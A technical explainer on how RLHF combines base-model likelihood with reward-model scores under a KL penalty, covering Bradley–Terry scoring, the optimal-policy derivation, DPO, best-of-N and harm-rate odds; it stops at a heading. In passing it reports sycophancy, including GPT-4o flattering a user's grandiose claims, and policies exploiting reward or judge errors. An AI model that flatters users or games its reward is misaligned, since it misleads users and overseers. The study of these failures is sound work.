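# Base-model likelihood and reward-model scores in RLHF: how they combine, and where both miss a harm

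## What do a language model's likelihood and a reward model's score measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people rate its answers more highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes. People judge the language model's outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to imitate those judgements, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and it is now one of several stages in training chat assistants.

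RLHF relies on two numbers. The likelihood is the probability that a language model gives to a particular answer. The score is the number that a second model, the reward model, gives to the same answer. Neither number measures the answer's quality.

### Likelihood

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining on a very large body of text adjusts the model so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The likelihood of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities:

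P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a likelihood of 0.36, the product of the three. For longer answers, the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and report a log-likelihood, which is zero or negative.

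Since almost every factor is below 1, almost every extra token lowers the total. Three invented answers show how much this matters:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −2.08 | −0.69 |
| Medium | 20 | 0.8 | 0.012 | −4.46 | −0.22 |
| Long | 200 | 0.8 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | −44.6 | −0.22 |

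The short answer has the highest likelihood, although each of its tokens is less predictable than the tokens of the other two. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that a test that picks the answer with the highest raw log-likelihood may often just pick the shortest. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this effect. *LUMOS* (2026) writes the result as the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. That mean is 0.5 for the short answer and 0.8 for the others.

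Dividing log-likelihood by the number of tokens doesn't allow a fair comparison between models that split text differently. Suppose two models both give a 40-byte sentence a log-likelihood of −12, but one splits it into 8 tokens and the other into 10. Per token they get −1.5 and −1.2, so the second looks better only because of its tokenizer. Per byte, both get −0.3. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, therefore uses the per-byte figure and converts it to bits, which gives 0.43 bits per byte here.

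The byte figure is not always the better choice, though. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for language model evaluations, points out that the tokenizer is irrelevant when one model ranks several answers to one question. Dividing by characters can then distort the ranking, since it changes how "yes" scores against "no" merely because one word is longer. Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood that the answer has without the question, so that stock phrases gain no advantage from being common everywhere. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, note that only the raw figure is a true probability under the model, and that the version that subtracts can yield a "probability" above 1. Standard RLHF uses the raw sum over the whole answer, and researchers use the normalised figures for comparisons afterwards.

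The pretraining loss is the negative log-likelihood per token, averaged over a large held-out text, and its exponential is the perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats a model with low perplexity as a good compressor of text, which is equivalent to being a good predictor of it. Comparing models by their loss requires measuring them all on the same text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, could compare 13 OpenAI base models because OpenAI had measured all of them on one fixed dataset from its own code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

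### Base model, fine-tuned model and reference policy

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. When the text is a question, an answer is only one possible continuation. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

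Supervised fine-tuning changes which replies are likely. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model on them with the same next-token loss, usually counting only the tokens of the answer. The fine-tuned model replies that the capital of France is Paris, and it now gives that reply a much higher likelihood than a list of further questions.

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning and here means a model treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reference policy is a frozen copy of a model, and training measures how far the changing model has moved from it. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the supervised fine-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The likelihoods in the training objective therefore normally come from a fine-tuned descendant of the base model, so it is imprecise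 to say that RLHF "stays close to the base model". The base model's habits restrain RLHF only to the extent that they survived fine-tuning.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it hard to give consistent marks to free text, so most RLHF data consists of comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn such choices into a number for each answer, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that is also familiar from chess ratings. It gives each answer a score r and sets

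P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training then minimises, over all the pairs in the dataset,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer is warm and suggests a single practice run, and the other bluntly tells the user to stop overthinking. If the reward model scores the warm answer 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4, the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater picks the warm answer. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picks the warm answer and 1.17 if the rater picks the blunt one. The loss also changes more than twice as fast with the gap in the second case (0.69 against 0.31 per unit of gap), so training adjusts the scores more when the rater's choice is surprising.

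Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, often the supervised fine-tuned one. They replace the output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with a small linear layer that turns the internal state at the last token into a single score. The layers below it start with the existing model's weights, which come from pretraining and any fine-tuning.

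The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the predicted preference at 69%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts don't set a zero point for any prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a medical answer does not mean that the poem is better, and a negative score does not mean that an answer is bad. For the same reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using scores as a safety threshold.

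Raters could compare answers to different prompts, which would give scores for different prompts a common zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical obstacle to this and argues that it can improve annotation quality, since answers to different prompts tend to differ more than answers to the same prompt. Raters still usually compare answers to the same prompt.

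The unit of the score is also unreliable, because it depends on an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the formula that converts a gap of 1 into a 73% preference follows if one assumes logistic noise around the score difference. A gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose one answer over another, not how much better the answer is. If nearly everyone prefers the tidier of two layouts, the gap should be large. If raters split evenly between two answers, one of which contains a dangerous dosage error, because half of them did not notice the error, the gap should be close to zero.

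RLHF data is also sparse. A chess rating is based on many games per player, but in RLHF the number of answers is comparable to the number of comparisons, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the scores are not well calibrated. When a pair has only one recorded choice, widening the score gap in favor of the chosen answer always lowers the loss on that pair, so the size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. Lambert reports that developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can end up with scores in different units.

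A reward model also reduces everything about an answer to one number, so a safe but useless answer and a useful but risky one can receive the same score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model, along with the model's inability to represent ties and its assumption that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### KL divergence

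RLHF needs a measure of how far the changing model has moved from the reference policy. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference policy, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. In words: draw answers from the current model, subtract each answer's log-likelihood under the reference policy from its log-likelihood under the current model, and average the differences. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so in practice training estimates the figure from the answers that the model generates.

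Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gives them 0.5 each has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the reference policy, while a model that never gives the rarer answer has a divergence of 0.11. If the reference probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the even split has a divergence of 2.76. The penalty is therefore severe for raising the probability of an answer that the reference policy almost never gives, but mild for dropping one that was already uncommon. Although people call KL a distance, it also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping the even split and the first pair of reference probabilities changes the divergence from 0.51 to 0.37.

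### The pipeline in order

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT took over, set the pattern that most descriptions of RLHF follow. Lambert gives its approximate sizes.

1. Developers pretrain a base model on web-scale text.
2. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 examples of prompts with good answers. A frozen copy of the result typically becomes the reference policy.
3. They sample several answers per prompt from a model, have raters compare them, and train the reward model on the comparisons. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts here.
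4. They run reinforcement learning on a further set of prompts, 31,000 for InstructGPT. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The last step maximises the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). Doubling all the scores therefore has the same effect as halving β, so the uncertain unit of the score matters in practice.

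Current recipes are longer. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million fine-tuning examples and another million preference pairs, then added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, with that program replacing the reward model. For several 2026 models, developers trained specialised experts separately and merged them at the end. A learned reward model remains useful where no program can check the answer, and programs very often can't check whether an answer is harmful.

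### Harm as a third quantity

Likelihood measures how common a text is, given the training data and the prompt. The reward model's score reflects which answers raters preferred, to the extent that the model has learned their choices. Neither definition includes harm, meaning the harm to the user or other people when someone relies on the answer. Both numbers can still fall as harm rises, for example when the training text seldom answers a polite question with an insult and raters mark insults down.

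People can approve of a harmful response when the harm is hard to see or pleasant to read. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from human approval, which differs from what is good. They cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit, and another in which people missed security holes that a coding assistant had introduced. More careful raters would catch some of these errors, but probably not the ones they lack the knowledge to recognise.

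In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert traces such behaviour to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive compared with being accurate. Casper and colleagues note that sycophancy also appears in models that have only been pretrained, and that it is unclear how much RLHF contributes. If both pretraining and RLHF contribute, a flattering answer can have a high likelihood under the base model and also get a high score from the reward model.

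## How does RLHF combine likelihood and reward into one policy?

In the last step of RLHF, training changes the policy π so as to maximise, for each prompt,

J(π) = (average of r(y) over answers y drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the score of answer y. Without the second term, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time, however rare that answer is under the reference policy. The KL term puts a price on such moves, and β sets the price. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the objective to control theory of the 2000s, from which Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019.

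### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the problem has an exact solution that can be derived in a few lines of algebra. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact proof.

1. Write the objective as one sum. Both terms are averages over answers drawn from π, so J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].
2. Move the score inside the logarithm. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the sum becomes J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
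3. Turn the denominator into a probability distribution. The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) are positive, but they don't generally add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all answers, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. Substitute π* into the sum. The result is J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the only optimum, and the objective's maximum is β log Z. Any other policy falls short by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses this identity. Maximising the objective, which is written as a reward with a penalty, is therefore the same as moving the policy toward a fixed target distribution. Dymetman recommends thinking of it this way.

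*From Approximation to Emergence* derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, which helps explain its form. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer y. If the value were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective, so the policy would not be optimal.

### A worked example

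Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with these invented probabilities and scores:

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Reference probability × exp(score) | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.70 | −2 | 0.095 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.05 | 1 | 0.136 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.481 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

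The fourth column shows the unnormalised weights for β = 1, and the fifth shows each weight divided by their sum, 0.481. For β = 0.5, the calculation is the same but with all the reward scores doubled.

At β = 1, the most common answer is the refusal, which has neither the highest reference probability nor the highest score. The helpful answer becomes more common than the refusal only when β drops below about 0.62. Although the reward model ranks the harmful answer last by a wide margin, the optimal policy still gives it one time in five because its reference probability is so high.

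The values of the objective show why the optimum stops there. The reference policy has an average score of −1.35 and no KL penalty, so its objective value is also −1.35. A policy that always gives the helpful answer has a score of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/0.05), or 3.00. At β = 1, its objective value is therefore −2.00, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged, while the optimum reaches −0.73. At β = 0.5, always giving the helpful answer has an objective value of −0.50, well above the reference policy but still below the optimum of −0.23.

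### Odds, ties and zeros

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes Z from the formula, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

In the example, the reference odds of the harmful answer against the helpful one are 14 to 1, a log-odds of 2.64, and the score gap is −3. Dividing the score gap by β and adding it to the log-odds gives −0.36 at β = 1, or odds of 0.7 to 1, and −3.36 at β = 0.5, or about 1 to 29. For a given β, likelihood and score therefore trade off at a fixed rate, and a big enough advantage in one always makes up for a deficit in the other. The same addition applies, with some care over averages, to a harmful trait that many answers share.

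If two answers have the same score, the second term vanishes, and their odds are the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Dymetman studies the case in which every answer scores either 1 or 0, as when a program checks the solution to a math problem. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. For example, suppose five answers have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. In the limit, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before, and the other two have probability 0.

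The reward model may miss a harm, for example by giving a dangerous dose of a drug the same score as the correct dose. No choice of β then changes how often the optimal policy gives the dangerous dose relative to the correct one.

If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, no finite score can raise it. Language models seldom give any token a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that whole answers can have extremely small probabilities. To make an answer of probability 10⁻²⁰ as common as one of probability 0.5, its score must be about 45β higher, which is 45 at β = 1 but only 2.3 at β = 0.05. A weak penalty can therefore, in theory, promote an answer that the reference policy would practically never produce, although the training run would first have to sample it.

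### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(score/β) as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a limited family of distributions for the closest one.

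Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the KL term is needed. Maximising the score alone would make a language model always produce the same top-scoring text, and they stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. A model that should produce varied text needs a distribution as its target. On their reading, RLHF can fail in two ways. The target distribution π* can be wrong, or training can approximate a good target badly. A harmful answer that survives RLHF may be common in π* itself, in which case better optimisation will not remove it, or it may be rare in π* and common in the trained model only because training approximated π* badly.

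The analogy has limits. The factor exp(score/β) is not the probability of anything observed, so Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls it a pseudo-likelihood in a generalised Bayesian update. The score may also be wrong in ways the update does not account for.

Developers also choose how strong the evidence is. Halving β squares the factor exp(score/β), which in ordinary inference would require a second, independent observation. Developers sometimes strengthen the evidence without changing β by stopping training, making the current policy the new reference, and continuing with the same reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimum after k such rounds is the same as the optimum of a single round with β/k, which in Bayesian terms means the same evidence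 has been counted k times.

The "prior" is how often the reference policy produces a given text, and it doesn't express a belief that the text is true or harmless. In the example, a posterior of 0.58 for the helpful answer means that the model gives that answer 58% of the time, not that the answer has a 58% chance of being right.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, the average score during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They also say it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

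RLHF can also be seen as conditioning, which means asking a predictive model what text would follow if certain things were known to be true. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) include reinforcement learning with a KL penalty among the ways to condition a model, but they are unsure whether conditioning is the best framework for RLHF. Strict conditioning rules out some answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. When scores take only two values, the optimal policy approaches strict conditioning as β goes to zero, as in the five-answer example, but graded scores change the relative probabilities at every β.

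### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The rest of the score, β times the log-ratio of the two policies, is the implicit reward. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the original scores of the harmful answer, the refusal and the helpful answer were −2, 0 and 1. Their implicit rewards are −1.27, 0.73 and 1.73. Each is 0.73 higher than the original score, so the gaps between answers are unchanged.

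Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this. The Bradley–Terry model needs only score gaps, so the constant β log Z, which nobody can compute for a real language model, cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the implicit reward in place of the score and trains the policy on the human comparisons directly, with the loss

−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

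With DPO, developers need neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it matched or improved the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue.

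DPO still depends on the reference policy. If the reference already prefers the chosen answer by 10 to 1, a policy that keeps those odds has an implicit reward gap of zero, and the loss still pushes it to favor the chosen answer more strongly. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios of policy to reference probability. It can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The probability that both lose goes to other answers.

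Given a value of β, the inversion yields a reward from any pair of models, such as a chat assistant and the model it came from. The newer model would be optimal for that reward, with the older one as reference. If training stopped early, this reward can differ a good deal from the score the developers used.

### Best-of-N

A policy can also improve its scores without any change to its weights. Best-of-N draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability of each answer exactly. Let F(y) be the chance that one draw from the reference policy scores at or below y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly below. Best-of-N returns y only if all N draws score at or below y and at least one of them is y itself. With no ties between different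 answers, that has probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

In the three-answer example, F is 0.70 for the harmful answer, 0.95 for the refusal and 1 for the helpful answer:

| Answer | Reference | Best of 4 | Optimum at β = 1 | Best of 16 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

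The columns are similar, but the two methods use the scores differently. Best-of-N uses only their order, so the unreliable unit of the score does not affect it. If the helpful answer scored 1,000 instead of 1, the best-of-N columns would not change, while the KL-penalised optimum would give that answer nearly all the probability.

When each answer is rare, as with long texts, the exact formula simplifies. Let u be an answer's score rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability by N·u^(N−1). Both *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derive this weight. With N = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer's probability falls to about a two-thousandth of what it was. No answer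 becomes more than N times as likely, whereas exp(score/β) has no such limit. However, if the score is log u and β = 1/(N−1), the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is exactly best-of-N.

Papers often report the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy as log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For best-of-16 in the example, the formula gives 1.84, but the true value is 1.58. The gap grows without limit as N increases, because the true divergence can't exceed log(1/0.05), or 3.00, which is its value when the policy always gives the helpful answer. The formula is accurate when repeated samples are unlikely, as is usual for long answers.

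*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) comes closer to the exponential formula with a variant that draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches π* with β = λ, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### How real training departs from the optimum

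The derivation treats the policy as a list of probabilities that can be set freely, but a real run adjusts billions of network weights using samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, limits the size of each update and only approximates the optimum. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the score once, at the end of the answer, and subtract a KL penalty at each token, equal to β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token.

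The first obstacle is sampling, because training can use an answer's score only after the policy generates that answer. With 16 samples per prompt, the helpful answer in the example, which has probability 0.05, does not appear 44% of the time. An answer that the reference policy generates once in a million attempts may never come up, even though the formula would count its reward like any other answer's.

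Code can implement the KL penalty incorrectly. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), citing Tang and Munos, reports that many open-source implementations computed the penalty's gradient by differentiating the sampled estimate of the KL divergence. For the plain log-ratio estimate, that gradient averages to zero on fresh samples. A run with this error can have a reasonable β in its settings while the penalty has, on average, no effect on the policy.

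Some algorithms also rescale the scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's score with those of the others sampled for the same prompt and, in its usual form, divides the differences by their standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, gives the example of a group of 16 in which one answer beats the other 15. That answer gets a training signal of 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or by 0.1, so exp(score/β) with the raw score no longer describes what the run is optimising. The recipe drops the division in its web-search stage, where an AI judge's scores are noisy, and the run without it scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation.

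A model with limited capacity may have no setting of the weights that produces π* exactly. Training then looks for the available policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), which can still differ greatly from π*. Dymetman compares two candidates for the five-answer problem above. The first nearly reproduces the ideal proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. For small enough β, the second has the higher objective value. A weak penalty can therefore narrow a policy to a few answers even though the exact formula would preserve the variety.

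*ARMOR* (2026) attributes the same narrowing to the small KL penalty for dropping answers. If the policy keeps only one answer, with a reference probability of 0.25, the divergence is 1.39. At β = 0.001, this lowers the objective by about 0.0014, which almost any gain in score outweighs.

Coefficients of that size, and smaller, are normal in recent work. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that advocate dropping the penalty as too conservative for training long chains of reasoning. *Rufus-Air* sets it to zero for most of its coding stage and then to 10⁻⁶ as a safeguard. In both examples, the rewards come from programs that check answers, so there is less reason to distrust a high score. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses rewards from learned judges and also trains without a penalty by default. It found that adding a penalty with a coefficient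 of 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent the policy from exploiting a judge's errors.

How strongly a given β holds the policy to the reference policy depends on the scale of the reward scores. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* is RLHF in the sense used here, with the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. On one public dataset of human preferences, that model gives the chosen answers −4.23 on average and the rejected ones −8.41. A gap of 4.18 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the lower-scoring one by 65 at β = 1 and by more than 10¹⁸ at β = 0.1. With scores on this scale, even a β that looks moderate gives an optimal policy that depends very little on the reference policy, except when answers have nearly equal scores.

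Early stopping then does much of what β does in the formula, which is to keep the policy close to the reference policy. *Rufus-Air* puts RLHF last so that the policy spends less time optimizing a reward it could learn to game, and it releases the checkpoint from iteration 29. Without a KL term, the optimum is a collapsed model, as Korbak and colleagues argue, but a run of this length need not come near that optimum. The drawback is that π* no longer predicts the result. Two runs with the same β and reward model can end at very different distances from the reference policy, so the measured KL divergence is a better guide than β to how far a model has moved.

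The recipe also lowers the scores of overlong answers when the raw score is positive, but leaves negative scores unchanged. Whether a long answer to a given prompt is penalized therefore depends on where the zero point lies, which the preference comparisons don't determine.

Even a small penalty can have visible effects. In the search stage of *Rufus-Air*, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without a penalty, but only to 0.94 with a penalty coefficient of 10⁻³. This may be partly because many search paths lead to an equally good answer, and the optimal policy keeps those paths in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, however small β is.

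The reference there was the model at the start of the search stage, after several earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. If each stage measures its penalty from its own starting point, the optimum after two stages is the first reference times exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores in the two stages. The penalty in the last stage then keeps the model close to what the earlier stages produced, including their mistakes, and only indirectly to the base model.

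No single value of β worked best in experiments that varied it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model and compared them with replay, a method that reuses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a meal-planning task, a β of 0.3 kept the answers about as varied as the initial policy's, and at least one of eight attempts was correct 82.5% of the time, against 79.7% with replay. On a mathematics task, the success rate with the same coefficient was only 20.7%, against 81.6% with replay. A strong penalty lowers the success rate less when the reference policy already gives many good answers than when it gives few.

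The training procedure also affects the result, in a way the formula can't account for. According to the formula, replacing the reference k times should give the same final policy as dividing β by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the two procedures reached similar reward-model scores, but that replacing the reference gave a significantly higher true reward.

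## When does the reward correct a harmful tendency of the base model?

Training makes an answer more common when its score is above a threshold. Dividing the optimal policy by the reference policy gives exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is greater than 1 exactly when r(y) is greater than β log Z. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the threshold is −0.73, so the refusal and the helpful answer become more common and the harmful answer becomes rarer. These changes are improvements only if the scores correctly reflect which answers are harmful.

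### Eight combinations of likelihood, score and truth

Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Taking both drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The answers in this table are invented, and a high score is one above the threshold.

| Likelihood | Score | Truth | Example | Effect of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Acceptable | A clear warning about bleeding | More common | Both right |
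| High | High | Harmful | A friendly "yes, that's fine", which raters also believed | More common | Shared failure |
| High | Low | Acceptable | A correct but curt "no" | Rarer | Reward-model error |
| High | Low | Harmful | A joke telling the user to try it and see | Rarer | Correction |
| Low | High | Acceptable | A warning that also suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers | More common, if training samples it | Correction |
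| Low | High | Harmful | A confident table of invented "safe" doses | More common, if training samples it | Reward-model error |
| Low | Low | Acceptable | A correct warning in dense pharmacological shorthand | Rarer still | Shared failure |
| Low | Low | Harmful | An insult, then advice to take ten tablets | Rarer still | Both right |

Likelihood and score conflict in the four middle rows. Training has the same effect on an acceptable answer as on a harmful one with the same likelihood and score, so the two numbers alone are not enough to tell a correction from a reward-model error.

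### The odds rule

A harmful tendency usually involves many different answers. Their combined probability follows from the formula for π*.

1. Let p be the probability that the reference policy gives some harmful answer to the prompt. Let m_harm be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over its harmful answers, weighted by how often it gives each one, and let m_ok be the same average over its acceptable answers.
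2. Adding up π*(y) over the harmful answers gives p × m_harm / Z.
3. Adding it up over the acceptable answers gives (1 − p) × m_ok / Z.
4. Dividing the first sum by the second cancels Z:

odds of harm after training = odds of harm before × (m_harm / m_ok).

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the odds of a harmful answer before training are 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33. The averages are 0.135 for the harmful answer and 1.29 for the other two. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these averages lowers them to 0.245, which corresponds to the 20% harmful rate found earlier. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an equivalent result for any unwanted trait and applies it to models that agree with users' false beliefs. Its β is the inverse of the one used here.

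If all harmful answers share one score and all acceptable answers share another, the ratio of averages is exp(−gap/β). Cutting the harmful rate from 90% to 1% reduces the odds of a harmful answer from 9 to 1/99, a factor of 891. The logarithm of 891 is about 6.8, so acceptable answers must score about 6.8β higher than harmful ones. Reaching 10% takes a gap of about 4.4β, and reaching 0.1% takes about 9.1β.

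The required reward gap depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the gap must be 6.8, which corresponds to raters choosing the acceptable answer 99.9% of the time. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.68 is enough, and raters need to choose it only 66% of the time. With a weak penalty, training can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that a modest majority of raters disliked, whether the answer is harmful or acceptable.

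The effect of a given reward gap on the harmful rate also depends on the starting rate. A gap of 2β lowers a rate of 50% to 12%, but a rate of 99% only to 93%. Shapira and colleagues express this as a factor of p(1 − p) in the change, where p is the rate at which the reference policy shows the trait. The factor is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

When scores vary within each group, the average of exp(score/β) gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose all acceptable answers score 0, while 98% of harmful answers score −1 and the other 2% score 5. The harmful answers have the lower average score, −0.88. At β = 4 their odds fall by about 17%, but at β = 1 they more than triple, because the 2% that score 5 contribute most of the average of exp(score/β). Shapira and colleagues point out that the direction of the change can reverse in this way as the penalty weakens. The reward tilt,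 which is the average score of harmful answers minus that of acceptable ones, determines the direction by itself only when β is large.

Best-of-N sampling can also correct a harmful tendency. If every acceptable answer outscores every harmful one, the selected answer is harmful only when all N draws are harmful. If 90% of the base model's answers are harmful, N must be at least 44 to bring the rate below 1%.

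No finite score gap reduces the rate of harmful answers to zero, because exp(score/β) is always positive. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) make the general point in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that every output that was possible before reweighting remains possible after it. If 1% of answers are harmful, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

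### What correction requires

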